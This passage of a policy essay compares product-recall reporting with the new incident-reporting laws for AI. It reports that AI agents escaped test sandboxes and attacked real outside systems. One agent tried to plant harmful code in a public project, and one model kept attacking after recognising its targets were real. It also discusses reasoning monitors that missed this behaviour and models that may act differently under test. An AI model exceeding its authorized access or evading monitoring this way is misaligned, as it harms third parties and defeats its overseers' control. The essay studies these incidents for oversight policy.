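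A third possibility is that US recall law covers only physical injury. That would explain why the Romo breach and the Neato shutdown aren't on the recall lists, but not why there are no recalls over falls or collisions, which cause physical injuries.

The law therefore probably explains why security and cloud cases are missing. Steering cases could be missing either because these robots rarely hurt anyone or because people rarely report the injuries. Rare injuries seem the more likely explanation for vacuums, at least where serious injuries are concerned, but the public record contains too little information to tell for mowers.

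Emergency-room records would help because they don't depend on anyone blaming the product. If coders separated robots from other vacuums and mowers, researchers could compare the numbers of burns, cuts, and falls. The CPSC's planned expansion of its hospital data would make rare injuries easier to find if the records identify the machine.

A survey of randomly chosen owners could measure under-reporting directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50,000 owners describe every incident. Five had a battery overheat, and four of them told the manufacturer. A total of 100 tripped over the robot or cut themselves, and two of them told the manufacturer. The company's files would contain four reports of overheating and two of trips or cuts, although trips and cuts were 20 times as common. The survey would also need to ask how bad each injury was, because one house fire may matter more than 100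 bruises.

Researchers could test the legal explanation by counting robot cases at authorities with wider powers, such as consumer and data protection agencies. Many cases without injuries would show how much the recall record leaves out. Some of the best evidence is in manufacturers' warranty return data, which the CPSC does not routinely collect.

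## Incident reporting for general AI systems

Robot vacuums, mowers and driver-assistance systems came under rules that lawmakers had written for simpler products. General AI systems, which people can use for many tasks, are getting their own rules. These systems include chatbots and software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other programs. As of December 2026, the main reporting duties are in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

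### The duties in law

The AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

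Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the act's chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different chapter, but chapter III contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably apply to few systems before December 2027.

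Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Omnibus also left fewer AI Act obligations that apply to machinery, so robot mowers will stay mainly under the older product rules.

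California's trigger is narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
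- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind, deception, can occur without harm, and it doesn't count when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. New York adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

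| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Provider | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Deadline | 2 days (infrastructure), 10 days (death), 15 days (other) | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
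| Who receives the report | National authority, in some cases the AI Office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
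| In effect | In practice from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2027 |

The American penalty figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York had originally planned fines ten times as high. IRMI reports that the state's attorney general enforces the law and that private citizens cannot sue under it. The Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

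The public cannot read the Californian reports, whereas complaints to the CPSC appear online. The statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) exempts the reports from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the legislators and governor who receive them may get redacted copies. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymized summary every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

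Many other countries have weaker rules or none. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 provisions on serious incidents and found that 19 specified no consequence for failing to report.

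### What the public databases hold

Research on AI incidents now relies mostly on two collections built from news. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe how it accepts submissions from the public and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more. The OECD's monitor searches reputable media and uses AI to sort the events it finds into incidents and hazards.

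The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database both include the breach of DJI's Romo vacuums, which the US recall system had no way to record. The OECD monitor has at least two entries for it. *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* names the company and lists psychological harm and harm to people's rights. *Robot Vacuum AI Security Flaw Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* does not name DJI and lists only harm to rights. Someone searching for DJI might find only one entry, while a count of incidents would include both. The AI Incident Database has one record, 1389, with one attached article from Popular Science.

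The second OECD entry also describes the flaw as "exploited", although Sammy Azdoufal reported what he found and DJI says it found no misuse. Both entries attribute the incident to an AI system malfunction, but the fault was a missing permission check on a server, which would have exposed an ordinary webcam just as easily. Neither entry includes the number of Romos sold or the date the flaw began, so readers can't use the monitor to calculate a rate or determine how long owners were exposed.

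A duplicated and partly mistaken entry is more useful than no record. The larger problem is failures that never become news. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong advice to thousands of people, journalists may not find any of those cases worth reporting.

### How recent agent failures became known

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Within a day, it found three incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration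 had left a connection open. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

That search had missed some records. In August, while assembling files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, Anthropic staff found more records of tests with internet access and then a fourth incident, from January. The company widened the search to about 481 million records. According to its September assessment, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as severe.

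Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and it attributed the behavior to recklessness and to reasoning biased toward conclusions that let the model continue its task. When researchers replayed one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

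On July 28, a security alarm alerted staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to unusual data transfers leaving a test system. The alarm came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the tests, and the activity had already been going on for three days. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. The institute found no resulting harm and published its account a week later.

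In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated versions of the UK incident. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

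No complaint or mandatory report revealed any of these cases. Anthropic began searching because a competitor had published its own failure, and it found the fourth incident because an outside reviewer wanted files. This resembles the Romo case, in which a customer found the flaw while trying to do something else.

California's law probably would not have required a report on any of the Anthropic or UK cases. Nobody died or was hurt, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The agent in the UK case deceived people, but only software developers outside the company that made the model. The EU definition is wider. In one incident a model copied user data in bulk and deleted records, which could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the company itself would first have to conclude that it did. The Record reported that the disclosures had raised questions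 among policymakers about disclosure standards.

### Fixed triggers

NHTSA's crash-reporting order brought in reports of crashes that owners' complaints missed, partly because triggers such as an airbag deployment are hard to dispute. The AI laws mostly require the company to decide whether its system led to the harm. If a user dies after weeks of conversations with a chatbot, the developer has to judge whether the conversations contributed, and it has an incentive to conclude that they didn't. The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73 of the EU AI Act, but reports required only after a death or serious harm will rarely provide early warning.

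Chatbot harms have no clear signal, like an airbag deployment, that could trigger a report. The harm may build up over months, and the company may never hear of it. The crash order offers a partial solution because it counts even an unverified allegation as notice of a crash. A similar rule for chatbots could require a company to file a report whenever it receives a lawsuit or letter claiming that its system contributed to a death, without requiring it to accept the claim. The rule would still miss cases in which the family never looked at the chat history.

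A workable trigger is easier to imagine for agents, because they act on other computers and leave logs. The law could require a report whenever an agent enters a system its operator did not authorize it to enter, even if it does no damage. This would probably have covered Anthropic's incidents and the UK one. However, none of the prompts in Anthropic's tests stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, and one model concluded that a real company with the same name as its fictional target was part of the exercise. The trigger would work only if operators had to specify beforehand which systems an agent may enter.

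### Near misses

Ford's case is the best argument for collecting near misses. Drivers' reports of incidents without a crash helped NHTSA see a pattern that would have been uncertain from the four BlueCruise crashes alone. The UK incident was also a near miss, because the attempt failed when one person refused the code. AISI drew lessons from it about internet access and live monitoring.

According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the Basel II banking framework uses near-miss data in managing risk. Yet none of the instruments in the survey of 20 jurisdictions imposes a binding duty to report an AI near miss. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines near misses but leaves the provider to assess whether one seriously undermines its safety case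 for the model. South Korea's guidance for financial firms goes further and treats a concern that an incident may occur as enough reason to tell the supervisor.

The comparison with aviation fails because chatbots could have far more near misses. If a chatbot gave 100 million answers about health a day and one in 100,000 were dangerous (both figures are invented), it would have 1,000 near misses a day, nearly all of them answers that the user ignored or checked. Investigators could not look into each one, and most would teach them nothing new. Quarterly totals by type, similar to NHTSA's early-warning data, and a random sample for officials to read would suit chatbots better. Individual reports make more sense for agents, whose near misses are fewer and easier to define.

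### Exposure

Tesla's reported crashes rose in 2026, but without mileage data, nobody outside the company could tell whether its cars had become worse. For AI agents, the published figures are already enough to calculate several rates, which differ enormously.

| | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Records examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
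| UK tests, all models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| UK tests, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

The last row uses the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). None of these figures measures how often Claude attacks strangers. Most of the 481 million records presumably involved no task that could lead to an attack, while the UK runs combined a difficult hacking task with open internet access. The UK runs were also not independent, because some agents reused accounts left by an earlier agent. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had both a task that invited an attack and a route to real systems, just as miles driven in fog matter more than total miles in the FSD case.

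Driving exposure is measured in miles, but AI use has no agreed unit. One message to a chatbot may ask for a recipe, while one instruction to an agent may start a day of work. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Hours of agent activity, broken down by type of task and by what the agent had permission to do, would be a reasonable start. AI companies can probably measure exposure more easily than makers of pool robots can, because their systems usually run on the companies' own servers, which record the activity.

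### Software versions

Waymo tied its school bus failures to one dated software release in its recall report. Outsiders cannot do the same for FSD, because Tesla redacts the version. A version field adds little work, and the European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems includes one. Reports under the Californian statute must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The statute does not specifically require the model's name or version, so the yearly summary may not show whether incidents cluster in one release.

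However, knowing the software version helps less in explaining the behavior of general AI than that of cars. A chatbot's behavior also depends on its instructions, tools and permissions, the conversation so far, and chance. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real. When researchers reran the model from points in the record of that incident, it continued on most attempts. A report on the incident would have described a version that stops itself, although the next user might well have seen it continue.

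A useful report therefore needs the complete record of what the system saw and did, in a form that can be replayed. Anthropic could revise its July explanation only because it had such records. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs took years to recover a comparable record. But chatbot records can include a user's medical history or family quarrels. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names does not reliably protect people, since attackers can sometimes identify them again. An investigator could examine these records under confidentiality, but companies should not publish them routinely.

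### Public narratives

Recall reports are valuable because they explain a fault in words that outsiders can check, as Waymo's did. The false Cruise report shows that such accounts are reliable only when the company is honest.

Anthropic's two accounts also show that early explanations can mislead. Readers who saw only the July version would have blamed a badly configured test. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the most worrying incident, so others could check its analysis. California's reports are confidential, so outsiders will not be able to check them in the same way. The Commission's approach, in which a first report gives the likely cause and a final report gives the definitive one, suits these cases better than a single filing.

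Narratives in AI incident reports carry a risk that most recall notices don't. An account of how an agent got into a system can help someone repeat the attack, and a description of how a user got dangerous instructions from a chatbot may work as a guide. Security researchers usually withhold such details until a repair is available, as the people who found the second Romo flaw did. If developers don't know how to repair a flaw, waiting could mean never publishing, but an official body could at least publish the type of failure, the harm and the model without the method.

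### Whether the repair worked

Because a recall was on file, NHTSA could open a recall query into whether Waymo's school bus fix worked. None of the three AI laws is built around recalls, and an incident report alone does not give a regulator a repair to check later.

Counting installations of a fix, as Tesla had to do for its Autopilot update, would be almost pointless for a chatbot, because the developer can change it for everyone at once. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download and run them. The developer can't update those copies, so old versions may remain in use for years, like robot mowers that predate a safety standard.

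Regulators need evidence that the behavior has become rarer, and Anthropic's September assessment includes some. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but far from a fix. The test has a weakness, however, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a mower cuts a wooden stick the same way in a laboratory as on a lawn. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They may therefore be safe in real systems, or they may be using the belief that an environment is simulated as an excuse to proceed.

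Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic tried one type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Autopilot's check for hands on the wheel failed in much the same way. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behavior. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Such a repair is easier to verify than a change in the model's tendencies, because an inspector can check whether a connection is closed.

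METR's review comes closest to a recall query. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. But Anthropic chose the reviewer and agreed to the terms, whereas NHTSA did not need Waymo's consent to open its query.

### People who are not customers

Systems that collect reports only from customers miss others affected by a product, such as Naibel Benavides Leon, who did not own a Tesla, and the Austin school district, which did not hire Waymo's taxis. AI agents make this gap more serious because the people they affect may have no connection with the company. The organizations that Claude entered had not bought those tests, and the maintainer who refused the harmful code was working on their own project.

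California and New York let the public report critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a reporting portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. It must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The Commission's draft form focuses on harm to users, while the OECD's reporting framework also covers groups such as children and businesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites NHTSA's complaint portal as one precedent, notes that reporting systems in other fields typically require companies to report and allow the public to do so voluntarily.

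A portal helps only people who know there is something to report. A pedestrian can see that a car hit her and read its license plate, but a victim of an AI agent may see an odd login or a message from someone who does not exist, with no sign that an AI was responsible or whose it was. Automated detection leaves gaps even inside companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, and those people presumably knew which service had failed.

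Online platforms could fill part of this gap, as the cameras on Austin's school buses did for Waymo. GitHub, which hosts software projects, worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Platforms see the behavior of many companies' agents and have less reason than the developers to overlook it. They could report suspected agents to an official body, though they would need a way to trace an agent to its operator.

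Some harms would not show up in any of these channels. If a chatbot makes a million people slightly worse at judging medical advice, there is no single event to report. A representative survey, or a count of outcomes like the CPSC's hospital sample, would measure such effects better than an incident database.

### Objections and replies

AI companies can object to the cost of reporting, as carmakers did with crash reports. The work looks small for a large developer with good logs, since Anthropic found its first three incidents a day after it began looking. A small firm that builds a product on another company's model may not have these records. New York's final law divides developers into two tiers, with the heaviest duties for those earning more than $500 million a year. The workload for regulators may be the bigger problem, since the CPSC already cannot follow up every complaint.

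Trade secrets justify withholding some details, such as training methods or an unrepaired security flaw, but not everything. Secrecy stops outsiders from finding patterns that officials have overlooked, as with Tesla's redacted crash narratives. The date, the model version, the type of harm and a short account of the incident would reveal little to a competitor, who can use the same model anyway. Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case, because even their existence may be confidential.

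Wider reporting duties would also bring in many weak reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) favors extending Article 73 to all types of incident, which would certainly increase the number of reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not use most of the crash records it examined for its comparison, but it could sort them because they shared standard fields. A large number of reports is therefore manageable if the forms are good and someone reads them. California's lighter duty to review public reports suggests that officials may not read them.

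The most difficult objection is that a reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Carmakers that collect little crash data have the same advantage. Punishing companies for what they disclose strengthens the incentive not to look, and a strict reporting duty might have made Anthropic less willing to search 141,006 test runs on its own initiative.

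One response is to make reporting safer for companies. India's AI guidelines separate the national incident database from penalties, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests liability protection for firms that disclose near misses. This seems reasonable when nobody was hurt, but if it extended to incidents with victims, people like Dillon Angulo would lose their claims in exchange for data they might never see. Protection for honest reports also has to come with penalties for false ones, like those Cruise faced.

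The other reply is to require developers to search for incidents, much as Consumer Reports proposed for carmakers. A developer would have to check its logs for defined events at fixed intervals and state how many records it had examined, as Anthropic did. Readers could then distinguish a developer that found no incidents in 100 million records from one that had not looked. There is little objection to this duty for internal tests. For customers' conversations, it would mean routine automated scanning of private messages, and the public would have to accept more surveillance in return for better evidence.
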